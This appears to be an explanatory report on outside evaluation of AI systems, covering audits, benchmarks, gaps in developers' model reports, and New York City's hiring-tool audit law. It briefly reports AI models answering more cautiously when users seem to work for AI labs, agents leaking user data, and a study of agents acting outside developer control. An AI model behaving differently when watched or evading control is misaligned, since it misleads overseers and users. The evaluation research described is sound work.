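# Outside evaluation of AI systems: compliance audits, independent benchmarks and published findings of harm

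## What counts as an outside evaluation, and who publishes them?

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a document that describes what the model is for, how the company tested it, how it scored and which risks the company found. The industry calls this document a "model card" or "system card"; a plainer name is model report. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, observe that people choosing a system commonly rely on the results in its card instead of running their own tests, partly because reading a card takes no computing power.

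An outside evaluation is a test or examination of an AI model, or of the company behind it, by someone who does not work for that company. Examples include a government laboratory having a new model attack a simulated computer network, and a reporter opening an account, posing as a teenager and recording the replies.

### Why a company's own tests are not enough

A company that reports on its own model earns money from that model and chooses the tests, how hard to push, and which results to publish. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that AI companies set their own rules and "grade their own homework". Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe a structural conflict of interest in which a firm that wants to launch quickly must also judge whether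 the launch is safe, so its safety staff can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. Close-knit teams also tend to stop voicing doubts. Testers can therefore report in good faith that they found no problems, when the test was too easy to reveal any.

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) compares AI developers to companies, which cannot audit their own financial statements, and to drug makers, which cannot approve their own drugs. Brundage and colleagues liken a system card to a financial statement, because management prepares it and somebody else has to check it. The comparison is weaker on standards. Accountants check against settled ones, but Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reported in September 2026 that no standard yet exists for a rigorous AI audit.

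Self-testing has advantages too. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) collected public comments on the matter, and its *Independent Evaluations* (2024) describes internal evaluations as more mature and robust than independent ones at that time. Insiders can see material that outsiders cannot. If the law required developers to publish every internal evaluation, they might test themselves less thoroughly. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), some developers also claim that they can get better performance from their models in a test because they know them well.

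Greater skill helps a tester find more, but it doesn't remove a conflict of interest, which gives the tester a reason to overlook problems or keep quiet about them. The NTIA therefore wanted both self-assessment, often as the starting point, and independent evaluation as a check on it. Brundage and colleagues doubt that it would be enough for companies to publish everything about their tests and let readers judge, because many of the details are rightly secret and the rest take expertise to interpret. They also have some evidence that outsiders find problems, since British and American government testers, working before release, identified safety issues that developers then fixed.

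So a reader who has only a model report cannot easily tell whether it is careful or flattering, though this does not show that any particular report is wrong.

### The terms

A first-party evaluation is a test that a company runs on its own model and reports itself, such as a coding test whose score OpenAI publishes in the system card for one of its models. A third-party evaluation comes from a person or organization outside the company, as when the non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how long a task an AI model can complete. Definitions of "third-party" vary. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a work on reporting flaws in AI systems, calls testers under contract to the developer "second-party" and reserves "third-party" for independent testers. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, an essay from the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group,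 applies the term to any outsider who assesses, audits or verifies a system. The broader definition works if the reader also asks whether the developer agreed to the test.

An evaluation is invited if the developer agreed to it. Invited evaluations often take place before release and give the evaluator access that the public lacks. On 16 November 2026, for example, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but noted that the company's chief executive had promised more. Until recently, invited testers often saw only the finished model, shortly before the public did, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

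An uninvited evaluation needs no agreement, because the evaluator uses only what any user or customer can reach. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026), for example, examined the social network X from outside the company, using part of its code but without being able to question its engineers. Most uninvited testers have only black-box access, which means they can see a model's inputs and outputs but not its weights (the numbers that training produces), inner workings or training records. A researcher who types questions into an ordinary chatbot account has black-box access.

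An audit is an examination that ends in a judgement on whether a system or company meets stated criteria. The audits of AI hiring tools that New York City has required under a 2021 law are an example, though CDT's essay treats that law as a warning because its scope appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. Researchers use the word more loosely, often for any close study of a system from outside, with no pass mark. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on AI audits, found that most mentions of an auditor don't indicate that person's position, qualifications or skills. Readers therefore learn little from a headline that a system "passed an audit" unless they know the criteria.

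A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a thousand exam questions with an answer key, that evaluators use to compare systems. Scores depend heavily on elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and effort an evaluator uses to draw out what a model can do. A model given a code editor and fifty attempts may break into a computer that it failed to break into on a single try. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A finding that a model cannot do something therefore applies only to the level of elicitation used in the test.

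The last is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A developer might promise to test every new model for the ability to help make a biological weapon, and to hold back any model that has it until stronger safeguards are in place. METR prototyped an early version of this idea, and many developers have since adopted policies based on it. A framework in principle gives an auditor something definite to check, but Brundage and colleagues found that companies' claims about their safeguards are often too vague to verify.

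### Three purposes

Some outside evaluations check compliance, meaning whether a system or a company does what a law, a standard or its own promises require. Regulators, insurers, investors and firms about to buy the system want to know this. A typical publication is an audit report that describes what the auditor examined, the criteria and evidence used, and the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full text to the company's board and sometimes to regulators, and a shortened or redacted version to everyone else. One commenter told the NTIA that the conclusion should be as close as possible to a plain yes or no, because an auditor may be liable for false assurance. Without agreed standards, though, an auditor may have to weigh many factors, and readers then need to see the method as well as the conclusion.

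Kalkar and colleagues argue that the verdict should hold only within an "evaluation boundary", meaning the specific version of the system, uses, users and setting that were evaluated. A new version needs a new evaluation, and a result from one workplace or country should not carry over to another by default. Several American states passed laws on such audits during 2026.

Other evaluators compare how well different systems do on the same tasks. Their readers are buyers, developers, researchers and some lawmakers. Reuel and colleagues note, for example, that the EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify models that pose systemic risks. These evaluators usually publish a leaderboard, a ranked table on a website, often with a paper that explains the tasks and the scoring. A ranking covers only what its tasks cover. Eric Syphard, head of AI at the contractor Booz Allen, complained to Curi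 (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, that many evaluations do not measure how often models create software vulnerabilities, or how much their responses vary from prompt to prompt.

The remaining purpose is to reveal limits or harms. The evaluator looks for things a system can do, or fails to do, that its maker has not told the public, and examines who bears the consequences. Researchers, reporters, campaigners and users all do this work. End users took leading roles in the audit in 39.7% of the documents in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*. The results typically appear in a paper or news story that documents particular behaviour and how the evaluator produced it, and may not include a pass mark or ranking.

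Such studies vary widely. METR's *Why donate?* lists a randomised trial in which experienced programmers overestimated how much AI tools helped them. In August 2026 Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, gave models the same tasks while changing who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work for an AI laboratory. The effect was small on average, but it is awkward for the whole field because testers may see slightly better behaviour than users do.

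### One chatbot, three results

Suppose that a company sells an imaginary chatbot, Wren, which answers patients' health questions on behalf of clinics.

A benchmark group gives Wren and its rivals 1,000 medical questions in written English. Wren gets 950 right and the nearest rival gets 930, so Wren ranks first in the table.

An auditor then checks Wren against the rules of the state where the clinics operate. The rules require a health chatbot to tell patients that it is software, store their messages securely, and connect anyone who describes an emergency with a human. The auditor reads the security records and sends 200 emergency messages in English. Wren handles all of them correctly and passes the audit.

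A few months later, a university team opens ordinary patient accounts. The researchers send messages describing the same emergencies, but worded the way people who speak little English, or who mix English with Spanish, would write them. Wren treats a quarter of these messages as routine. The researchers then look for real cases and find patients who stayed home with chest pain because the chatbot had told them to rest.

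All three results are correct. If 20 of the 1,000 benchmark questions resembled these patients' messages, Wren could have failed every one of them and still scored 950. The auditor checked the rules as written, using messages in standard English, so the audit did not cover these patients. If one patient in fifty writes this way, a service with a million patients has 20,000 of them.

Wren is an invented example of a familiar pattern. Reuel and colleagues point out that a model can do well on capability benchmarks and still spread stereotypes or leak sensitive information. Brundage and colleagues recount that financial auditors have long struggled with an "expectations gap", in which the public takes a clean audit as a guarantee that there is no fraud, while the auditor's job is to give reasonable assurance. The university study also has limits, as it does not show that the company broke the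 rules or that Wren is worse than its rivals, which the team did not test.

### Who publishes, and who pays

Government institutes have the most public money and some of the best access. On 1 December 2026 the UK institute, AISI, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes how two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated network in every completed run. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the result shows what they can do rather than what a member of the public could get from them. AISI puts its funding at £66 million per financial year. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) puts the 2026 funding of AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, at about $10 million.

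METR is a prominent non-profit evaluator. Its recent publications include the *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the leading AI companies could act outside their developers' control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR's funding comes mostly from donations, along with a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones, but it accepts large amounts of free model use from developers, which a reader may fairly count as in-kind support.

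Some outside evaluators work at universities, which pay them through salaries and grants. Princeton's HAL project, for example, runs a leaderboard for AI agents. Academic freedom does not fully protect these researchers' independence, because testing large models is expensive and some developers offer free credits for safety research. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work on how researchers who depend on a company's resources come under pressure even when nobody censors them.

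Campaign groups mostly rely on donations too. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, publishes the AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades companies on their safety practices. Journalists depend on subscriptions and advertising. Kalkar and colleagues cite news reports from 2026, including one by Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz about AI agents that leaked user information. Commercial testers such as Booz Allen evaluate systems for paying clients, who need not publish the results. Some firms in this market also have a stake in the models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) calls for separating those who help to train models from those who evaluate them.

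An evaluator can therefore be outside a company and still depend on it. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001, paid its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, seeks to prevent such arrangements. Under its terms, AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator or do other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on what the evaluator finds.

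Personal ties are harder to rule out. Curi reports that METR took part in an inquiry into an OpenAI security incident, and that a lead investigator in the inquiry is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation ended. Companies and safety officials answer more generally that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked in the leading laboratories are well suited to test those laboratories' models.

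Adan and colleagues define an independent evaluator as one that is free from influence, can run and repeat its own tests, and lasts long enough to keep doing so. Even a government body can fall short of this definition. In a 2025 joint exercise on AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new test tasks on fraud and translated material into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing. Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran the models itself.

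## What do outside evaluations cover that developers' reports leave out?

Outside evaluations add the most information about a model's effects on people, such as whether it repeats stereotypes, writes hateful text or works worse for some groups than for others. Developers' reports often skip these subjects or cover them in a single sentence. Outsiders can add much less about how a company built its model, because the company holds the records of the training data, the electricity use and the workers who labelled the data.

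Most of the evidence comes from Reuel and colleagues, who collected 186 reports developers issued with new models and 248 sources that appeared after release. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties, 17 from developers and 20 from both. The study covers foundation models, which are general-purpose models that nobody has yet built into a particular product.

The researchers scored each source from 0 to 3 on how much detail it gave about a category of social impact. A source that did not mention bias got a 0, and one that said only "we check for bias" got a 1. A source got a 2 if it gave a result on a named benchmark but said little about the method. It got a 3 if it described the data, the measure and the limits in enough detail for a reader to understand the result properly. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85.4% of them.

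First-party reports had an average score of 0.77, and outside evaluations had an average of 2.64. The table shows how many release reports had nothing on each category and how many scores the outside evaluations produced. A paper that tests ten models can produce ten scores.

| Category | Release reports with nothing on it | Third-party scores |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
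| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental cost | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy and data protection | 83% | 162 |
| Financial cost | 54% | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 92% | 0 |

The last row is about the pay and conditions of people who label training data or screen harmful material. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned them.

### Why companies report less than they did

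Reporting on environmental cost has fallen sharply. Release reports had an average score of 2.25 on it in the third quarter of 2022 and 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Those quarters contain only four and eleven models, from different mixes of developers, so following one company over time is more informative. Meta described its bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release in the sample. Reuel and colleagues saw similar declines at Google and Anthropic. Across the industry, the trend in reporting on bias is less steady, as the average score fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the next.

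Developers publish some of the omitted information later. Fairness results for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 came out a year and a half after the model did, and Google and Mistral also published environmental figures late for some models. By then, many customers had already chosen a model.

The researchers also interviewed ten people about the reasons for these gaps. One employee of a for-profit company said that evaluations are run if they help sell a product, if they affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". They added that bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay". Another interviewee said that companies leave out environmental figures to avoid looking bad. Sensitive content gets more attention because a chatbot that produces slurs embarrasses its maker.

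Other interviewees gave more innocent reasons, saying that good tests do not exist for many of the categories and that non-profit developers lack the staff to invent them. Reuel and colleagues accept this explanation for privacy and labour, but not for environmental impact, because companies used to report it and so evidently know how to measure it.

The interviews suggest motives but don't show how common they are. The researchers found the interviewees through their own contacts and were instructed in the interview guide to show them the charts of missing evaluations before asking for an explanation. Three of the ten interviewees worked at universities or a civil society group, so they were not describing their own employers' decisions.

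### How much of the gap survives?

The difference between 0.77 and 2.64 comes partly from how the researchers collected their material. They searched for outside evaluations in each category, kept only peer-reviewed papers, and added public leaderboards. An outside paper on bias is therefore scored only on bias, while a release report is scored in all seven categories and gets a zero for each one it leaves out.

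In the study's tables, zeros make up 873 of the 1,302 scores for release reports, or 67%. The figure of 0.77 seems to include the fuller reports that some developers published later. The release reports alone average about 0.56, which rises to roughly 1.7 without the zeros. The gap to the outsiders' 2.64 is then a little under one point, about half the gap from 0.77. On financial cost the gap disappears, because developers who mention the subject score about as well as outsiders, and both score badly.

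The zeros still matter, because a hospital that wants to know whether a model leaks personal data can't find out from a report that omits privacy, however good the rest is. Outsiders' omissions should count for the same reason. Reuel and colleagues also give averages for each developer in which a category that no outsider tested counts as zero. Outsiders still average higher than the company for Anthropic's models (1.66 against 0.51) and Google's (2.11 against 1.30), but lower for those of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates (0.43 against 0.86).

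The paper's statistical analysis adjusts for the developer, its country and the year. In six categories, the odds of a higher score were about 9 to 106 times lower for first-party reports than for outside evaluations. This analysis uses the same zeros, so it does not remove the problem. The paper's text describes a disparity in all seven categories, but its results show no clear difference for labour, which had no outside evaluations to compare.

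The remaining half of the difference is in detail, which is not the same as quality. A paper that thoroughly describes a poor test can still earn a 3. Peer reviewers expect papers to explain their methods, but nobody can reject a company's model card for leaving them out. Reuel and colleagues state that they did not judge whether the evaluations were sound. They also disclose that some members of their research coalition had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

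A newer study, *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problem of omissions by looking at cases where a developer and an outsider both reported a result for the same model. It gathered about 102,000 results on 5,816 models, mostly to build a common format for such reports. In the paired cases, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of the fields for basic settings, such as the wording of the prompt, and developers had filled in 0.0%. Information missing from the database may still appear in the original documents. Even so, the result supports the view that outsiders give more detail, though it also suggests they are much less thorough than an average of 2.64 out of 3 implies.

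Readers can seldom check one source against another. *Evaluation Cards* found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. Where several organizations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. The accompanying guide, the EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers*, gives the example of a leading model for which outsiders reported 69% of the results, but the developer reported all the results in some categories.

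These averages don't include tests for dangerous capabilities. Reuel and colleagues looked at joint evaluations by METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AISI but excluded them because those evaluations cover subjects, such as biological weapons, that fall outside the seven categories.

### The models that outsiders neglect

Outside researchers mostly study famous models. American models get the most attention in the sample and Chinese models the second most, a pattern Reuel and colleagues attribute mainly to popularity. Google's models have 242 third-party scores and Alibaba's have 216. EuroLLM, a model from a European consortium, has one, as does the American company Genmo.

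This pattern makes sense if the aim is to protect the largest number of users, but it leaves users of smaller models with little to rely on except the developer's own claims. An interviewee added that some regions have fewer resources for evaluation, so models built for their languages may also be harder to test. The researchers admit that they favoured well-known models in choosing their sample. The real imbalance may be larger, since the data leaves out models that no one noticed.

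### What only the developer knows

Anyone with an account can ask a chatbot 1,000 questions and count the offensive answers, but this won't reveal how many people labelled its training data, where they lived or what they earned. To calculate the carbon emissions from training, an outsider needs to know how much computing the company used and where, because electricity is cleaner in some places than in others. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't even disclose the zip code of a data centre. In the study by Reuel and colleagues, Anthropic's models have 101 third-party scores for sensitive content and none for environmental impact.

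Outsiders can estimate some of these things, but their estimates may be badly wrong, and only the company can correct them. Willison (2025) posted one such correction, from a writer who reports that Anthropic got in touch after the writer published an article. The company said its Sonnet 3.7 model was not in the class of models trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

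When a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can run the model on their own machines and measure the electricity it uses to answer. But the weights do not include a list of the training texts. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

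The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much of this information companies volunteer. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether the company discloses the energy used in the final training run. Companies got a point for each disclosure, whether or not it reflected well on them. The average score was 40.69 out of 100.

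| Subject | Average share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% |
| Usage data | 25% |
| Computing used in training | 26% |
| Risks | 32% |
| Capabilities | 40% |
| Acceptable use policy | 69% |

Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact. Twelve published tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability scores help sell a model, while evidence of risk may expose its developer to lawsuits.

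No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. If a model has already seen a test's questions, a high score may reflect memory more than skill. The missing disclosures can weaken outside evaluations as well as developers' own, because outsiders who run the same tests usually can't check the training data for overlap.

The average score on the Index fell between 2024 and 2025, but much of the fall may come from changes in the Index. Its makers replaced 55 of the 100 indicators, kept only nine unchanged and made several stricter. They also added four companies, all of which scored 32 or less. Without those four, the 2025 average is about 49, compared with 58 in 2024.

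There is better evidence that particular companies actually disclosed less. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still came third. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% of those approached in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to the results page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). This affects the scores too, because companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably better.

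IBM scored 95 and earned every available point on data, computing and the other resources that go into a model. It published a budget of about $10 million for its Granite 3 8B model, including $4 million for data processing. Wan and colleagues conclude that secrecy is largely a company's choice. IBM's example is not conclusive, because publishing details of an 8-billion-parameter model sold to businesses would reveal fewer commercial secrets than doing the same for a leading chatbot. Copyright lawsuits also give companies a reason to withhold information about their data. But those pressures don't explain why companies with similar businesses disclose such different amounts.

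Developers now share some information only with governments or selected partners. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which tracks what 13 organizations publish about their models' effects after release, found uneven progress and warned that both voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), the review drew on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports, and covered practices such as sharing usage data and reporting incidents. If a developer discloses a model's energy use only in a confidential filing to a regulator, university researchers have no data with which to check the figure.

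## How do outsiders test whether a system or company meets a law or standard?

A compliance checker first picks one written duty and decides what observable fact would show that someone had met it. The checker then collects evidence of that fact, compares it with whatever threshold the requirement sets, and states what the result leaves open. Much of the difficulty is that laws often use words such as "appropriate" or "substantially", which nobody can measure until someone defines them more narrowly.

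New York City's closely studied law on hiring software illustrates each step. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that the city became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms when it began enforcing the law in July 2023.

### The duties in New York's law

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows an employer to use an automated tool to screen job applicants, or staff seeking promotion, only if an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before it uses the tool. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

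The law therefore creates two checks. The auditor checks whether the tool favours some groups over others. A regulator, researcher or applicant can then check whether the employer obtained an audit, posted the summary and gave notice.

The city's rules bar people from auditing a tool if they helped develop, distribute or use it, work for the employer or the vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But the city does not approve auditors or keep a list of them.

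### The impact ratio

The city's rules measure bias with an impact ratio. The auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and then divides it by the highest rate of any group.

Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for a job, and the tool advances 40 of the women and 60 of the men. The women's impact ratio is 0.40 ÷ 0.60, or 0.67. The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Asian women.

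When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor finds the median score and compares the share of each group that scored above it. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. If half of the women and half of the men score above the median, the impact ratio is 1, even if the employer interviews only the top 5% of applicants and nearly all of them are men.

A ratio of 0.67 fails the "four-fifths rule", under which American federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls this "merely a rule of thumb". Passing or failing it does not settle whether a tool discriminates unlawfully.

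Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide for employers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, states that the law requires no specific action in response to an audit's results. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.67, or even 0.2, complies with this law if it publishes the figure and gives the required notices. It may still be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination, which have their own legal tests.

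Small groups create another difficulty. New York City's rules include a worked example with 2,571 applicants of known race and sex. The lowest impact ratio is 0.789, for Native American or Alaska Native women, of whom the imaginary tool selected 7 out of 17. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these women make up 0.7%. The exception has a good statistical reason, but here it would remove the only ratio below 0.8. In the real audits that Wright and colleagues read, auditors had left out 20% of the impact ratios on this ground, mostly those of Indigenous groups.

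### What evidence the auditors use

The city specified the calculations but left much of the rest to the auditor. According to Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, the auditor is left to decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Access is difficult because the law binds employers, most of whom lease their tools from vendors. An auditor hired by the employer typically can't inspect the vendor's training data or the model's inner workings.

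Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and 53% of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone.

Auditors are supposed to use records of how the tool treated real applicants. If there are too few records, they may use "test data" instead, and the city has set no requirements for that data. Of the 44 reports, 16% relied on test data. Some auditors had made up applicants' scores with a random-number function, and some test data produced identical selection rates for every group, so those figures don't show how the tool treats real people.

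When audits use real records, employers that share a tool may pool their data, and Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that had posted it. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. The city forbids auditors to guess these details, so auditors leave those applicants out of the calculation and report how many they excluded.

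The researchers worked out how much the missing applicants could matter, by assuming that all of them belonged to a single group:

- lowest possible selection rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)
- highest possible selection rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants, the highest selection rate for any group is 50%, and the race of another 20 applicants is unknown. The reported ratio is 0.90. If all 20 were Black and the tool rejected them, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 120 and the ratio 0.75. If the tool selected all 20, the ratio would be 1.08.

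By this method, 70% of the published ratios could actually be below 0.8. The researchers accept that the assumption is extreme, and the figure fell to 28% when they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones. Either way, a reported ratio just above 0.8 is weak evidence if many applicants are missing from it.

Some auditors nevertheless announced clear verdicts. One firm declared that tools had "passed", even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

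### Why a missing audit does not prove a breach

Checking employers looks simpler, because it means looking for an audit summary on their websites. In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and check 391 employers. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates and firms ranked as leading internship providers. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, searching its website and its pages on two job sites for an audit report and a notice to applicants. They did not apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants.

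| Employers | Number | Audit reports | Notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other single criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. The evidence therefore does not show that about 95% of employers were breaking the law. If two companies buy the same program for scoring résumés, one might give the score 60% of the weight in its decisions, while the other gives it 30% and the recruiter's opinion 40%. Only the first company needs an audit, and applicants cannot see the weights. Fisher Phillips, an employment law firm, calls this a loophole because employers can properly regard themselves as exempt if human managers play the predominant role.

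Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", meaning that an outsider finds no evidence of compliance but cannot tell whether the law applies. They list seven possible explanations for a missing document. The employer may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool is exempt. It may still be looking for an auditor. It may have sent its notices by email or post, put the documents somewhere hard to find, or be hiding an audit. Only some of these would be breaches, so the researchers can count the employers that published an audit but cannot calculate what share of those covered by the law complied.

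The researchers also arranged for Consumer Reports, a consumer group, to email the employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Two of the others supplied an audit that the students had missed. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York to comply with the law. This suggests that the law can change behaviour without producing an audit for researchers to find.

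Employers with bad results have a reason to keep them private. A published ratio below 0.8 could help someone suing for discrimination, and Wright and colleagues calculate that failing to comply with the city's law costs at most $547,500 a year. In a companion interview study, several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down a report with low ratios before their study began. The employer did not answer their questions, and it may have stopped using the tool.

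Selective publication could help explain why only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in their study were below 0.8. The 53% that Gerchick and colleagues found isn't directly comparable, because it is the share of audits with at least one low ratio, and an audit can contain dozens of ratios. Gerchick and colleagues also had a later and much larger collection.

### The state checks the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published an audit of how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The office judged the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department responsible. In one case the caller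 was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated some of the city's checks. The department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. From the same material, the Comptroller identified at least 17 potential violations, which concerned the quality of audits, the independence of auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies had posted the results. All 32 companies had published something, because the list came from research by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union. The 17 potential violations are therefore evidence of how well the city checked published audits, but not of how many employers without one were breaking the law.

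The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mostly on complaints because its resources were limited. There is reason to doubt its confidence, because most of the test complaints were misdirected. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations without them. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations, although it may look at some.

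Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller concluded that the law does allow such investigations but that the department rarely conducts them. Both published summaries of the Comptroller's work come from firms that benefit when employers worry about enforcement. DLA Piper sells legal advice, and Timko and Schmidt's firm, DCI Consulting, produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The two summaries agree on the counts, but their predictions of tougher enforcement deserve some caution.

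### Turning the EU AI Act into benchmarks

Compliance is easy to test when a hiring law prescribes a formula. The EU's AI Act covers far more systems, and many of its requirements are broad principles. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) from ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI tried to make compliance with the Act measurable for language models. They started from six ethical principles in the Act, found the articles that apply each principle, translated those articles into technical requirements and chose benchmarks for the requirements they could measure.

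The Act requires, for instance, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system. To test this, the team wrote 74 scenarios with yes-or-no questions, some deliberately misleading, in which a model should deny being human. The model's score is the share of correct answers. Other requirements were harder to turn into tests.

| Requirement | Test in COMPL-AI | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and security | Questions with misspellings or other changes, and attempts to make the model break its rules | 0.40 to 0.83 |
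| Protection of personal data | Prompts that try to draw out personal details from likely training text | Every model scored 1 |
| Marking of AI-written text | Search for a hidden watermark | Every model scored 0 |
| Explainability | No adequate test exists | No score |

The researchers tested 12 models, and overall scores ranged from 0.72 for Llama 2-7B and Mistral-7B to 0.84 for GPT-4 Turbo. Developers have long since replaced these models, so the scores are only of historical interest, but the problems with the method remain relevant. The privacy scores were perfect because the tests could not detect memorized personal data in any model, but the models may still have memorized some. Privacy and data governance was one of the five scores averaged into the overall score. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo drops to 0.80 and Mistral-7B to 0.66.

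Averaging also lets strong results make up for weak ones. Mistral-7B scored 0.40 for robustness and safety but 0.98 for social and environmental well-being. The team gave the principles equal weight because the Act does not rank them. But a company can't excuse a breach of one legal duty by performing well on another.

According to its code page, a version of COMPL-AI now runs on Inspect, a common framework for AI evaluations, with 23 benchmarks "and growing" and a public leaderboard. In 2024 the team said it aimed to help developers assess themselves, not to rank models in public. The team is now inviting contributions that would extend the suite to the EU's Code of Practice, a 2025 document that explains in more detail how developers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations.

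### Can a benchmark score show legal compliance?

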